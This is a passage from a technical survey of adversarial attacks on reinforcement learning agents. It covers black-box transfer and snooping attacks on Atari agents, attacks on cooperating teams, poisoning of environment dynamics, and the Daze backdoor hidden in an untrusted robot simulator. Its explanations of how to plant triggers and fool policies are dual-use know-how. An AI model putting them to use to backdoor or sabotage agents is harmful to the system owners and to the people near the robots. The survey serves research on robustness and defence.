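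Attacks that used the victim's own weights did the most damage, followed by attacks transferred from a policy trained with the same algorithm, and then by attacks transferred from a policy trained with a different algorithm. Even this last group significantly lowered the victim's score in most games, especially when the attacker could make larger changes.

The differences nearly disappeared for attacks that concentrate their changes on a few pixels. In most combinations of game and algorithm, these attacks worked almost as well when computed from an agent trained with a different algorithm as when computed from the victim's weights. This may be because a large, visible change, such as a fake ball, would mislead any agent that has learned to follow the ball.

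These results measure how much less effective an attack is when the attacker doesn't know the weights or the algorithm. They can't show how much the simulator contributed, because every attacker had access to the exact game.

### The temporal attack of 2026

In February 2026, He and colleagues gave their black-box attacker the same access to the environment, and they defended this choice by pointing out that many earlier papers had used this setup.

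The AAT attack makes more use of the simulator than FGSM, which treats each observation separately. AAT takes its earlier perturbations into account. In the black-box version, the attacker first trains a substitute agent whose architecture differs from the victim's. The attacker then attacks the substitute with four existing methods and with random noise, and records 40,000 sequences of play. These are used to estimate each perturbation's advantage, which is how much more it helps the attack than is usual in that situation. A transformer then learns to produce a perturbation from the recent history and a target advantage. During the real attack, another network predicts the highest advantage available, which the transformer uses as its target.

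The table shows the average score of a DQN victim over ten runs. Pong scores range from −21 to 21.

| Game | No attack | FGSM, white-box | FGSM, black-box | AAT, white-box | AAT, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 355.83 | 34.30 | 118.32 | 6.56 | 28.32 |
| Pong | 19.83 | −20.31 | 18.38 | −20.96 | −18.34 |
| Chopper Command | 3,555.83 | 401.32 | 2,015.46 | 408.68 | 568.56 |

In Pong, FGSM had almost no effect without the victim's weights, but AAT still made the victim lose nearly every point. How much a simulator helps therefore depends heavily on how the attacker uses it. Results were similar for victims trained with A3C, TRPO and PPO in these three games.

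The paper also covers Qbert, Seaquest and Space Invaders, but those results are hard to use because they appear to contain a copying error. All the black-box averages for Qbert, and most of those for the other two games, match the white-box averages to two decimal places.

FGSM transferred much better in Huang and colleagues' experiments than it did here in Pong. Their surrogate shared the victim's architecture, which may explain the difference, but the two papers also trained the agents and limited the perturbations in different ways. He and colleagues report that AAT's black-box results depend little on which substitute the attacker uses, which would mean that having the right game matters more to this attack than guessing the victim's algorithm.

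### Whether an attacker with a simulator is black-box

Inkawhich and colleagues call it a "rather unrealistic assumption" that attackers have unlimited use of the environment. The owner of a proprietary system has no reason to release a copy of the environment. Reconstructing it from outside is difficult because some of the signals the attacker would need may travel over private or encrypted channels. Inkawhich and colleagues therefore study attackers who only eavesdrop.

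A second objection is that a simulator may reveal most of what the policy learned from. The simulator supplies the environment's responses, and the same learner run in it will probably choose similar actions. For a classifier, this would be like having the owner's training data, which NIST counts as part of white-box knowledge along with the architecture and hyperparameters. Huang and colleagues' better-informed attacker has close equivalents of all three. If the owner had used a common random seed, such as 0, and fully deterministic software, this attacker could repeat the training run and obtain the victim's exact weights.

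The best argument for labelling attacks that use a simulator as black-box is that many simulators are public. Chen and colleagues cite simulators for driving, robotics and games. An owner who trains an agent in one of these can't assume that attackers lack access to it, so a definition of black-box that excludes simulator access would make the agent seem safer than it is.

A simulator also doesn't reveal which policy the owner's training run produced. *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (2020) compared policies trained by different algorithms for the same simulated robots. On a four-legged robot called Ant, more than 78% of the adversarial states found for one policy also worked on each of the others, but states found for one policy rarely worked on any other on a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah. Two attackers with the same simulator can therefore differ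 greatly in success.

Many threat models specify little about the environment. Xiao and colleagues list Huang and colleagues' transfer attack as needing no queries and no knowledge of the architecture or parameters. They note in the text that the attack requires the original training environment, but their table has no column for this.

*Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* uses a stricter definition, under which the attacker also lacks the victim's hyperparameters and activations but can still train directly against the victim. In a simulated contest where one humanoid robot tries to block another, an attacker trained this way won 84% of the time. The training required a simulator containing a working copy of the victim, which is more than Huang and colleagues' attackers had.

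"Black-box" accurately describes what these attackers know about the policy, but it leaves out their access to the environment. How much that omission matters depends on how hard the simulator is to get.

### A public game, a trading market and a factory robot

The omission hardly matters for an agent that plays Pong. Anyone can download the game, save it at any point and replay it as often as they like, so it would be unrealistic to assume that an attacker lacks a simulator.

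The attacker may not even need a simulator of the game the target agent plays. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (2021) took a perturbation calculated on an agent that played Crazy Climber and applied it to a Pong agent, whose performance fell by 65.9% even though its training was meant to make it resist such attacks. Both are Atari games, though, so the result doesn't show that a simulator of something unrelated would work.

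Someone attacking a trading agent can simulate the market, but real traders may respond differently from simulated ones. *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (2020) describes a simple simulation that predicts how the attacker's orders will change the order book, the list of outstanding buy and sell orders that the victim reads. To track which of the attacker's orders remain in the book and which ones other traders have accepted, the simulation relies on an assumption also used in commercial software for testing trading strategies. The simulation is differentiable, so the attacker can calculate gradients through it, which an ordinary game engine doesn't allow.

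A simulated market also allows experiments that are impossible in a real one. *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents* (2023) runs the same market twice in parallel to measure how an attack affects the victim. In a live market, the attacker can't be sure what would have happened without its orders.

Live trials may also be expensive. In *Adversarial trading* (2021), an attacker in a simulated market reduced the profits of a market maker, a trader who continually offers to buy and sell. But the attacker lost about 50,000 on average, while the other investors' average loss fell from 4,000 to 2,000. At that rate, 100 practice runs in a real market would cost the attacker 5 million. Calling an attacker on a trading agent black-box therefore leaves out whether it has a simulated market to practice in and how closely that market resembles the real one.

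Simulator access is hardest to assume for a factory robot. An attacker could buy the same model of arm and download a general robot simulator, but would still have to guess the layout of the workspace, the weight of the parts and the friction in the gripper. Xiao and colleagues warn that accurate models of the dynamics may not exist for real robots and self-driving cars. Practicing on the production line would be risky, because engineers would soon notice a robot that keeps dropping parts.

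The factory's owner may have a much better simulator, built to train the robot. An employee who copied it could train surrogates for months without touching the robot. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) describes how an attacker who supplied the simulator could tamper with the training. If the employee never saw the policy, Huang and colleagues' definition would make them a black-box attacker, even though the simulator is perhaps the most useful thing to steal after the policy.

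## Watching the agent without a simulator

An attacker who can't get the factory's simulator may still be able to watch the robot work. In passive observation, the attacker records some of the signals that pass between the agent and its environment, but can't query the policy or run the environment. The recording contains only the states that come up in normal operation and the agent's actions in them. The attacker is passive only while gathering information, and alters the agent's observations during the attack, as most test-time attackers do.

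Inkawhich and colleagues give the example of a self-driving vehicle that sends its camera feed over a wireless network to a server, where the agent runs. The server returns the actions on a separate channel, and the rewards may come from somewhere else. An attacker who can tap only the camera channel sees the video but not the actions or rewards.

Several attacks that sound passive need more access than this. The attacker in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* (2019) watches the victim's actions and rewards but also has a replica of the victim's environment. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2024) uses "black-box" for an attacker who sees the policy's inputs and actions and "no-box" for one who sees only the inputs. Both kinds of attacker learn by feeding the victim false observations and seeing what happens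 next, so the victim has to take part in the attacker's training.

*Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls its setting "strict black-box" because the attacker sees only observations and actions. During training, however, the attacker controls the environment and can take over the target agent's actions. *SEBA* (2025), an attack on agents that act on images, uses a learned model of the environment to reduce the number of trials in the real environment, but still needs some.

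### Four kinds of snooping

Inkawhich and colleagues call their attackers snoopers and name each setting after the signals the attacker can see: states (S), rewards (R) and actions (A). Every snooper can read and alter the states. In each setting the attacker trains a proxy, a surrogate that learns a task related to the victim's but not identical to it.

| Setting | What the attacker sees | Proxy | What the proxy predicts |
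|---|---|---|---|
| S | States | "Psychic" | The next screen |
| SR | States and rewards | "Assessor" | The discounted reward still to come |
| SA | States and actions | "Imitator" | The victim's action |
| SRA | All three signals | Any of these | Any of these, plus the best moments to attack |

The imitator is an ordinary classifier. Each recorded state is a training example, and the action the victim took is its label. To train an assessor, the attacker waits for an episode to end, then labels each state with the sum of the discounted rewards that followed it. These labels don't include the victim's actions, but predicting them requires the assessor to use whatever features make a state good or bad for the victim, such as the position of the ball.

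The psychic sees neither actions nor rewards. But actions leave traces on the screen: if the victim's paddle is further left in the next image, the victim probably moved left. The psychic therefore learns the dynamics averaged over the victim's choices:

$$\text{psychic}(s_t) \approx \mathbb{E}_{a_t \sim \pi}\left[\mathcal{P}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\right]$$

To predict where the paddle will be, the prediction model has to predict what the victim will do. It also has to predict everything else that moves, such as the fish in Seaquest, so it is a noisier guide to the policy.

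It may seem odd that a network that outputs a picture can help fool one that outputs a move. FGSM, however, uses only the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. If two networks rely on the same pixels in similar ways, their gradients can have a similar pattern even when their outputs have nothing in common. Inkawhich and colleagues express this as an ideal, in which the proxy $M$ minimizes the average over many screens $x$ of

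$$\left\| \nabla_x J_M(x) - c\,\nabla_x J_\pi(x) \right\|$$

where $J_M$ and $J_\pi$ are the losses of the proxy and the victim. The constant $c$ allows for a difference in scale. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry, so any positive $c$ gives the same perturbation. The attacker can't calculate this quantity, because it contains the victim's gradient, and has to hope that training on a related task will make it small.

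The psychic and the assessor also have a version of the zero-gradient problem found in DQN policies. The attacker has no correct answer to measure the loss against, so it uses the proxy's own output as the target. Because these proxies predict numbers, the error is then exactly zero, and so is the gradient. Adding a small constant to the target solves this.

### Proxies against a simulator-trained surrogate

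Inkawhich and colleagues attacked DQN and PPO agents in Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest at five perturbation sizes, and averaged the victim's score over ten episodes. For comparison, they let another attacker train an identical agent in the victim's environment as a surrogate. The imitators had a different architecture from the victims, so they didn't benefit from a correct guess about the network.

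Attacks designed on the imitators worked about as well as those designed on the surrogate in all four games. Attacks designed on the assessors usually needed larger perturbations to do the same damage. Attacks designed on the psychics were generally less effective than those designed on the imitators or the surrogate, except in Breakout, where they were about as effective.

The paper's explanation is that the next screen in Breakout is predictable. The ball's path follows from the current image, and nothing else moves except the victim's paddle. The psychic therefore only has to work out the victim's next action, which an imitator learns directly. In Pong, the psychic also has to predict a second paddle. This explanation was made after the fact and is based on one game out of four, but it fits maps of which parts of the Seaquest screen mattered to each network. The psychic responded to anything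 that moved, while the imitator's map was the most similar to the victim's.

An iterative version of FGSM did no better than the single-step version, although it should find more damaging perturbations. Inkawhich and colleagues suspect that the extra steps fit the perturbation too closely to the proxy, including the ways the proxy differs from the victim.

An attacker who sees all three signals can also choose when to attack. It trains a second psychic that predicts the next screen for each action the victim could take, and has the assessor estimate the value $V$ of each predicted screen. The attacker perturbs the current state only if

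$$\max\left[\mathrm{softmax}(V)\right] - \min\left[\mathrm{softmax}(V)\right] \ge \beta$$

for some threshold $\beta$. If three actions lead to screens worth 1, 1 and 1, the difference is 0 and the attacker waits. If they are worth 2, 0 and 0, the difference is about 0.68, and the attack is more likely to cost the victim something. This did markedly better than perturbing at random moments, but worse than letting the simulator-trained surrogate choose the moments. A surrogate agent has learned by trial and error what follows a bad move, whereas the assessor has watched only one competent player.

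An imitator can replace a simulator, but the attacker may first have to observe the agent for a long time. For these results, the attacker filled a buffer with 100,000 recorded steps, trained on it 30 times in batches of 64, and then refilled it, continuing for a total of 2.5 million training iterations. If one iteration is one batch, that comes to about 5.3 million recorded steps, or four days of continuous play at 15 actions per second.

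### Predicting the next ten actions

Zhao and colleagues assume an attacker that sees states and actions but not rewards, an SA attacker in the terms above. It knows nothing about the victim's network or training and works from 500 recorded episodes.

The model is a sequence-to-sequence network, a design common in machine translation. One branch processes the recent observations, another the recent actions, and a third the current observation. The network combines the three and predicts either the next action or the next ten. To choose how many past steps to use as input, Zhao and colleagues tried every length up to 50, training each for 1% of the full training time, and kept the most accurate. The table shows how often the fully trained networks correctly predicted a DQN agent's actions in episodes they hadn't trained on.

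| Game | Next action | Next ten actions |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 93% | 83% |
| Space Invaders | 86% | 82% |
| Pong | 97% | 97% |

The average is about 90%. These figures describe an unattacked victim, and they don't directly measure whether the two networks have similar gradients, which FGSM depends on. Two networks can agree on every recorded screen while relying on different pixels, and then the gradient of one is a poor guide to the gradient of the other.

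The attacker then calculated perturbations on this network with FGSM and projected gradient descent. It altered only the current observation, because the earlier ones were already in the victim's memory. Zhao and colleagues measured how often the victim's action changed in Cartpole, where these perturbations changed it more often than random Gaussian noise of the same size did. But in Cartpole, Pong and Space Invaders, the perturbations lowered the victim's score by little more than the noise did.

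In Pong, a perturbation with an L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) of 0.8 was enough to make the agent fail. Spread evenly over an 84 by 84 image, that changes each pixel by about 1% of the range from black to white. In Space Invaders, the perturbation needed a norm of at least 4.0, or about 5% per pixel.

Changing more of the victim's actions may not lower its score further. Many wrong moves are harmless, as in the earlier example of a Pong agent with the ball at the far end. Other changes leave the agent's move the same. Kos and Song (2017) point out in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* that Pong's six actions have only three distinct effects, so an attack can switch the agent from one "up" action to another.

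The proxy also gets worse as the attack goes on, because each successful perturbation pushes the victim towards states that are rare in the recording. Zhao and colleagues saw their attacks weaken after the start and suggest this as the cause. Imitation learning has the same well-known problem, where small errors lead to unfamiliar states, which lead to larger errors. An attacker who could query the policy could fill the gaps in the recording.

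The network makes possible one attack that Zhao and colleagues consider impossible with noise. Because it predicts ten actions ahead, the attacker can perturb one observation now to change an action several steps later. They call this a time-bomb attack and give the example of someone who makes a truck full of fuel crash five seconds from now, to have time to get away.

They trained the network on a DQN agent and used it to attack agents trained with two other algorithms, A2C and Rainbow. The success rate varied a lot between games and learners when each pixel could change by up to 0.3, but was consistently above 70% when the limit was above 0.7. Changes of that size are easy to see, although they last for only one frame. Also, an agent that has left its original path will take many different actions later anyway, so changing some later action is much easier than causing a particular crash.

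### Random noise as a baseline

Anyone who reports that a black-box attack works is usually also claiming that the attacker gained something from what it learned about the victim. To check this, we can split the victim's loss of score into two parts:

$$R_{\text{clean}} - R_{\text{attack}} = \left(R_{\text{clean}} - R_{\text{noise}}\right) + \left(R_{\text{noise}} - R_{\text{attack}}\right)$$

An attacker could do some of the damage without watching the victim at all, and only the rest depends on the proxy. Suppose an attack lowers a Pong agent's score from 20 to −15, but noise of the same size already lowers it to −12. The recording then accounts for only 3 of the 35 points lost. This result would show that the agent is fragile, but it would show almost nothing about how useful passive observation is to an attacker.

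Zhao and colleagues criticize earlier work for leaving out this noise baseline, but Kos and Song had included it two years earlier, in a white-box attack on an A3C agent that played Pong. Noise of up to 0.02 per pixel had little effect on that agent, and noise of 0.05 did severe damage. FGSM with the victim's own gradients succeeded in tests at 0.001 and 0.005, so noise is much less effective than an accurate gradient. The more likely explanation for the 2019 result is that the sequence network's gradients weren't accurate enough, or that the victims were so fragile that accuracy hardly mattered.

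Inkawhich and colleagues also found that small amounts of uniform noise badly damaged ordinary agents. They blame the training data, since Atari screens lack the noise and lighting changes found in photographs. So they trained all the victims in their main experiments with uniform noise added to the screens, which barely affected normal play. This training shrinks the first part of the sum above, so most of the remaining damage should come from the proxy. That makes their finding that imitators rival surrogates more convincing.

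Even a comparison with random noise can make an attack look more effective than it is. FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full $\epsilon$, while uniform noise between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ has a root-mean-square change of only about $0.58\epsilon$ per pixel. The noise is therefore smaller overall, despite having the same maximum. Noise that moves every pixel by exactly $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random gives a fairer comparison. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) uses both kinds of noise.

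The attacker in that paper works from 20 recorded episodes but can also practice in an environment that matches the task, so it has more access than a snooper. It tries to make the victim break safety rules, such as staying inside a boundary. The attack caused more violations than either kind of noise in 12 of 15 combinations of task and perturbation size. It also drove a small physical robot car off the track in 17 of 19 runs. The car left the track in none of the 5 runs with uniform noise and none of the 20 runs with no attack.

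Training against noise gave limited protection against the attack. In a simulated task where a car drives in a circle, the standard victim averaged 48 violations per episode under random noise and 97 under the attack. Three victims retrained with perturbed observations averaged between 0.1 and 15 under noise, but still 65 to 72 under the attack. An owner who tested these agents only with noise would greatly overestimate their safety.

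Attacks using recordings of a different policy trained for the same task did a median of 1.03 times as much damage as attacks using the victim's own recordings. An attacker might therefore learn enough by watching a similar robot elsewhere.

### Attacking a team without imitating it

The attackers so far try to predict the victim's actions, its rewards or the results of its choices. The attack on cooperating agents that Andam and colleagues first posted in August 2025 requires none of these predictions. Agents in a team need compatible views of their surroundings. Two warehouse robots that see the same shelf in different places will struggle to work around each other, however good their policies are.

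The paper studies two attackers. The first can read and perturb the agents' observations, which corresponds to the S setting. Its attack, Misalign, trains a network on the relationships between the agents' observations and uses it to make their views inconsistent. The second can perturb the observations but can't read them. Its attack, Hadamard, is also meant to make the agents' views inconsistent, but it uses no data from the victims.

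Andam and colleagues tested both on 22 tasks: ten in which agents forage for food, six in a robot warehouse and six battles in the video game StarCraft. They compared both with a white-box attack, an attack that imitates the victims, and random noise. The noise baseline was demanding because they tried several kinds, including noise that drifts over time, and reported the most damaging one at each perturbation size.

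- In foraging, at least one of the two attacks matched or beat the imitation attack in 6 of the 10 tasks.
- In the warehouse, the attacks came close to the imitation attack in all but one task.
- In StarCraft, Misalign beat the imitation attack at many perturbation sizes in five of the six battles, and in two it came close to the white-box attack.

Hadamard consistently beat noise in the warehouse and often did so in foraging, even though the attacker sees nothing. It struggled to beat noise in three of the StarCraft battles. It matched or outdid Misalign in the foraging tasks where each agent sees only part of the field, because the agents' observations are only weakly related there and Misalign's network has little to learn from.

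The count of 6 out of 10 is based on the better of two attacks for each task, but a real attacker who can't see the rewards wouldn't know which one was working.

Misalign worked well with as few as 1,000 recorded steps, and larger recordings didn't consistently improve it. The Atari snoopers used thousands of times more data, though they had to handle images instead of short lists of numbers and learn about a policy. The attack can also cause delays. At the largest perturbation size, one foraging task took almost four times as long as usual.

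### What the strictest attackers still need

Inkawhich and colleagues openly assume that the attacker can change what the agents see, even when the attacker sees nothing. Other work on such attacks makes the same assumption. In their wireless vehicle example, the attacker has to replace the video on its way to the server without causing a noticeable delay, which is much harder than listening in. The 2026 attack on the physical robot car altered the camera image after the robot's software had converted it to numbers, and didn't try to fool the camera itself.

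The attacker also needs to know the format of the input, which for Andam and colleagues means the number of agents, the number of entries in each observation and the range of values for each entry. The range determines what counts as a small change. The *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* experiments used perturbations of up to 0.2 for most of the simulated robots but no more than 0.007 in a driving simulator, because the sensors use different units. An attacker who can read the observations can work out the format from a recording, but one who can only write to them has to get it from a manual or a similar product.

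Choosing the size of the perturbation is harder without feedback. Researchers try several sizes and plot the victim's score at each. But an attacker in the S setting can't directly tell winning from losing, so it has to choose a size without knowing whether a smaller one would have been enough.

Finally, the victim must have stopped learning. Andam and colleagues make the same assumption as Zhao and colleagues and freeze the weights before they attack. A victim that kept learning might adapt to the attack. When Kos and Song retrained their Pong agent on screens with random noise or FGSM perturbations, it learned to withstand FGSM, including perturbations much larger than those it had trained on. A victim still learning during an attack would get some of the same retraining, because the altered observations would become part of its training data, and the test-time attack would then be a form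 of poisoning.

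## Knowing a component versus controlling it

Attackers differ in what they can change as well as in what they know. Control engineers separated the two early. Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, study attacks on controllers that run machinery over a network, such as one that regulates water tanks by wireless. They write the attacker's interference at time $k$ as

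$$a_k = g(\mathcal{K}, \mathcal{I}_k)$$

where $\mathcal{K}$ is what the attacker knew about the system beforehand and $\mathcal{I}_k$ is the data it has read so far. The channels that the attacker can write to determine where $a_k$ enters the system. These three resources can come apart:

- An eavesdropper reads signals but can't disrupt anything.
- A denial-of-service attacker blocks signals without reading them or knowing how the system works.
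- A replay attacker records normal sensor readings and plays them back later to hide physical damage. It reads and writes, but this part of the attack needs no model of the system.
- A zero-dynamics attacker sends false commands whose effects never show up in the sensor readings. It needs an exact model of the machinery but reads no signals during the attack.

If the labels depend on knowledge of how the system works, the zero-dynamics attacker is white-box and the replay attacker is black-box, even though only the replay attacker sees live data.

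In reinforcement learning, an attacker might change the agent's observations, actions or rewards, the environment dynamics, the stored training data or the behavior of another agent. An attacker can know a component without being able to change it. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021), the attacker knows the victim's policy or Q-values but has only read access to the victim's memory, and can change only what the victim observes. With write access, it could replace the policy instead.

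*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) makes a similar distinction for agents that learn a model of their environment. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the learned model's parameters directly, while in data poisoning the attacker can influence only the training data and must rely on the learner's training to alter the parameters.

The table sorts attacks by what they change and how much the attacker knows, and it includes three that this report hasn't discussed yet. In *Spiking Pitch Black* (Xu, Qu and Rabinovich, 2022), the attacker adjusts settings of the training environment, such as the wind, without knowing what those settings do. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) trains opponents against a victim whose network the attacker can't inspect. SleeperNets, an older attack that *Beware Untrusted Simulators* uses for comparison, edits the experience stored in the victim's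 memory.

| What the attacker changes | Attacker with detailed knowledge | Attacker with little knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations*: knows the policy or Q-values | Hadamard, by Andam and colleagues: knows only the input format |
| Actions | White-box attack by Liu and Lai: knows the MDP | LCB-H, also by Liu and Lai: knows neither the MDP nor the learner |
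| Rewards | Rakhsha and colleagues, 2020: knows the MDP | Xu and Singh: assumes only an efficient learner |
| Dynamics | Rakhsha and colleagues, 2020: knows the MDP | Xu and colleagues, 2022: knows neither the MDP nor the learner |
| Stored training data | SleeperNets: reads the recorded experience, including rewards | — |
| Another agent's behavior | Casper and colleagues: reads the victim's activations | *Adversarial Policies*: sees only the contest |

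### Daze and the untrusted simulator

In February 2026, *Beware Untrusted Simulators* presented Daze, an attack that is hard to place in the table. The attacker writes a robot simulator, hides the attack in it and releases it for others to use. The simulator receives actions and returns states. The victim's own code calculates the rewards, as is common with simulators such as MuJoCo and PyBullet, so the attacker can't see or change them. The attacker also doesn't know which task the victim will train for or which learner the victim will use, and can't query the policy.

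The attacker wants to plant a backdoor like TooBadRL's, with a trigger and a target action. Earlier backdoor attacks taught the target action by giving the agent extra reward for it. Daze instead changes the effects of the agent's actions. On a small share of training steps, the simulator adds the trigger to the state it returns. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulator returns the same state without the trigger, and the agent chooses again. If the agent does anything else, the simulator replaces the agent's actions with random ones for several steps.

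A robot that moves at random usually does badly, so the victim's own reward function already penalizes random movement. Suppose that normal play from some state is worth 10, and a period of random actions reduces this to 6. When the trigger appears, the target action is worth about 10 and every other action about 6. The attacker doesn't need to know either number, only that random actions are worse than normal play.

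The paper formalizes this in two theorems, which assume that the best policy never chooses actions at random. The first is that any optimal policy in the poisoned simulator takes the target action whenever the trigger appears. The second is that such a policy is also optimal in the honest simulator when there is no trigger, so ordinary testing wouldn't reveal the backdoor. Both theorems apply only to optimal policies, which deep learners such as PPO seldom find exactly, so experiments are needed to measure how well the attack works in practice.

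In three simulated robot tasks, with the trigger on 1% of training steps, Daze made PPO agents take an action close to the target in 92–99% of the triggered states. Two older attacks that read and change rewards reached 20–66% and 0–8%. The comparison probably overstates Daze's advantage, because the older attacks were designed for agents with a fixed list of actions and had to be adapted for these tasks.

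The comparison is fairer on four Atari games, where agents do have a fixed list of moves. Daze succeeded 98–100% of the time and the older attacks 88–100%, so the attacker lost little effectiveness without access to the rewards. Daze was less reliable against a DQN agent in Breakout, where it succeeded 74% of the time with the trigger on 0.3% of steps and 90% with the trigger on 1%.

The poisoned PPO agents usually scored about as well as clean ones when there was no trigger. The largest relative drop in the robot tasks was about 11%, for a robot that carries a ball on a plate, and scores for that task varied a lot between training runs.

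The researchers also ran two of the poisoned policies on physical robots, using a plus-shaped piece of foam hung from the ceiling as the trigger. A wheeled robot that normally waited at an intersection drove into another robot, and the ball-carrying robot spun around, crashed and dropped its ball. The paper documents these runs with videos and speed plots, but its success rates for the two tasks come from simulation, so the runs show that the backdoor can work on real hardware but not how often it does. The runs also required one more kind of control, since someone had to put the foam where the robot's camera would see it.

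Daze doesn't fit a single row of the table either. The paper points out that the simulator's physics stay the same and that the attack only cuts the link between the action the agent chooses and the one the simulator carries out. That makes it an attack on actions. But during a random spell, the probability of the next state after the agent chooses $a$ is

$$\mathcal{P}'(s' \mid s, a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b} \mathcal{P}(s' \mid s, b)$$

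which is the same for every $a$. To the learner, this is a change in the dynamics. The trigger is also a change to the observations.

The knowledge labels do no better:

- "White-box" is right about the dynamics, since the attacker wrote them. But it suggests that the attacker also knows the rewards, which belong to the MDP, or the policy's weights. An owner might then expect to stop the attack by keeping these secret, which would have no effect.
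- "Black-box" is right about the policy, the learner, the rewards and the task. But it brings to mind an outsider with a few queries, whereas this attacker supplies every state the agent sees in training.
- "Gray-box" is right because the attacker's knowledge is partial. It would fit just as well someone who had read the reward function and could change nothing.

The paper avoids the problem by stating that the attacker has neither "read" nor "write" access to the rewards. This also suggests a better defense than secrecy, and the paper recommends simulators whose code the victim can inspect.

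### Poisoning the dynamics

Someone who writes a simulator can make it do anything. Most attackers who change the dynamics have less freedom, and papers differ in how much they assume these attackers know.

In Rakhsha et al. (2020), the attacker knows the MDP and can change either its rewards or its dynamics. Changing the dynamics is more natural in some applications. In a warehouse, for example, supply and demand determine how stock levels change, so an attacker who places false orders changes the dynamics.

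In the earlier two-state example, the attacker could make "safe" the better choice by lowering $p$, the chance that "risky" leads from X to Y, instead of cutting a reward. It would have to lower $p$ from 0.1 to below about 0.067, where $4.5p - 0.3$ turns negative.

An attack on the dynamics isn't always possible, though. Suppose that Y gives a reward of 0.5 per step instead of 1, and the attacker wants the agent to choose "risky", which gives 0.2. Neither state can now be worth more than 5. Even if the attacker makes "risky" always lead to Y, it is worth only $0.2 + 0.9 \times 5 = 4.7$. Taking "safe" once and staying in X before switching to "risky" is worth $0.5 + 0.9 \times 4.7 = 4.73$. No choice of transition probabilities makes "risky" the better action, but an attacker who controls the rewards can do so by lowering the reward for "safe".

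Rakhsha and colleagues prove that their reward attack always has a solution, while an attack on the dynamics may have none. The best attack on the dynamics is also harder to compute. Changing a reward doesn't affect how much time each policy spends in each state, so the attacker can compute those times once, but changing the dynamics alters them for both the target policy and its rivals.

In *Transferable Environment Poisoning* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021), the victim crosses a grid of hilly terrain, and its chance of moving from one cell to the next depends on the cells' relative heights. The attacker can't set these probabilities directly and has no access to the rewards, but it can change the heights at regular intervals during training to push the victim towards a different path. The attacker is itself a reinforcement learning agent, and its penalty combines how far the victim is from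 the target policy with how much the terrain has changed.

The paper tests three levels of knowledge about the victim:

- The white-box attacker knows the victim's learning algorithm and current policy. Its victim ended up taking the desired action in 95% of the target states, against 85% and 40% for two attacks that change rewards.
- The first black-box attacker knows the policy but not the algorithm. It prepared on one of three simple learners and attacked the others, with success rates above 80% within 3,000 steps.
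- The second black-box attacker knows neither and has to infer the policy from the victim's recorded states and actions. It eventually did as well as the white-box attacker but took longer.

All three attackers know how the terrain determines the dynamics, so "black-box" here refers only to the victim. The paper also lists Rakhsha and colleagues' attack among earlier white-box work. It describes white-box attackers as knowing the victim's algorithm and policy, but the attacker in Rakhsha and colleagues' work doesn't know them.

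The 2022 paper removes the attacker's remaining knowledge and calls the result "double-black-box". The attacker can adjust the environment's settings but doesn't know its dynamics, how the settings affect them or how the victim learns. It watches the victim's states and actions, and a neural network compresses them into a short summary that is enough to predict the victim's next action and the environment's next state. The attacker then looks for settings that bring this summary closer to the summary of the behavior it wants.

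On the hilly grid, this worked about as well as the white-box attack from 2021. In a simulated moon landing, the attacker used wind to keep a spaceship hovering near a flag instead of landing. The similarity between the victim's path and the one the attacker wanted reached nearly 100% for a DQN victim after two rounds of changes to the wind, and passed 90% for a PPO victim after three. Xu and colleagues measure this similarity with the attacker's own summaries, so a path could score well while differing in ways the network doesn't capture.

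| Attacker | What it knows about the environment | What it knows about the victim | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakhsha and colleagues, 2020 | Rewards and dynamics | That it learns efficiently | Rewards or transition probabilities |
| Xu and colleagues, 2021, white-box | Dynamics and how the terrain affects them | Algorithm and policy | Terrain heights |
| Xu and colleagues, 2021, black-box | The same | The policy, or only recorded behavior | Terrain heights |
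| Xu and colleagues, 2022 | Nothing beforehand | Only recorded behavior | Terrain heights or wind |

The last attacker starts with almost no knowledge but needs a lot of access. It learns its strategy by repeatedly attacking a practice victim, resetting the environment each time. On the grid, this took 300 to 800 rounds, and the number rose as the attacker put more weight on keeping its changes small. That is feasible in a simulator with adjustable settings but not on a factory floor.

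### Influence through a shared world

An attacker may also have no special access to the environment and simply act in it, as another driver does on a road. Schott and colleagues treat such an agent as a disturbance to the victim's dynamics. If the other agent chooses action $b$ with probability $\pi_{\text{adv}}(b \mid s)$, the victim's own action $a$ leads to $s'$ with probability

$$\mathcal{P}_{\text{victim}}(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{b} \pi_{\text{adv}}(b \mid s)\, \mathcal{P}(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

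The attacker can't change $\mathcal{P}$, the rules of the shared world, but it changes $\mathcal{P}_{\text{victim}}$ whenever it changes its own behavior.

An opponent can also influence what the victim sees. In *Adversarial Policies*, simulated opponents beat strong victims with movements that looked random, after less than 3% as much training as the victims had received. The attack stopped working when the researchers hid the opponent's position from the victim. The opponents evidently won by confusing the victim with their movements, even though they had no direct access to its input.

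*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) goes further and uses agents that take no part in the victim's task. A neutral agent might be an extra car on a highway that isn't racing or cooperating with anyone. It can't alter the environment's code, the victim or any other agent, and it sees only its own surroundings.

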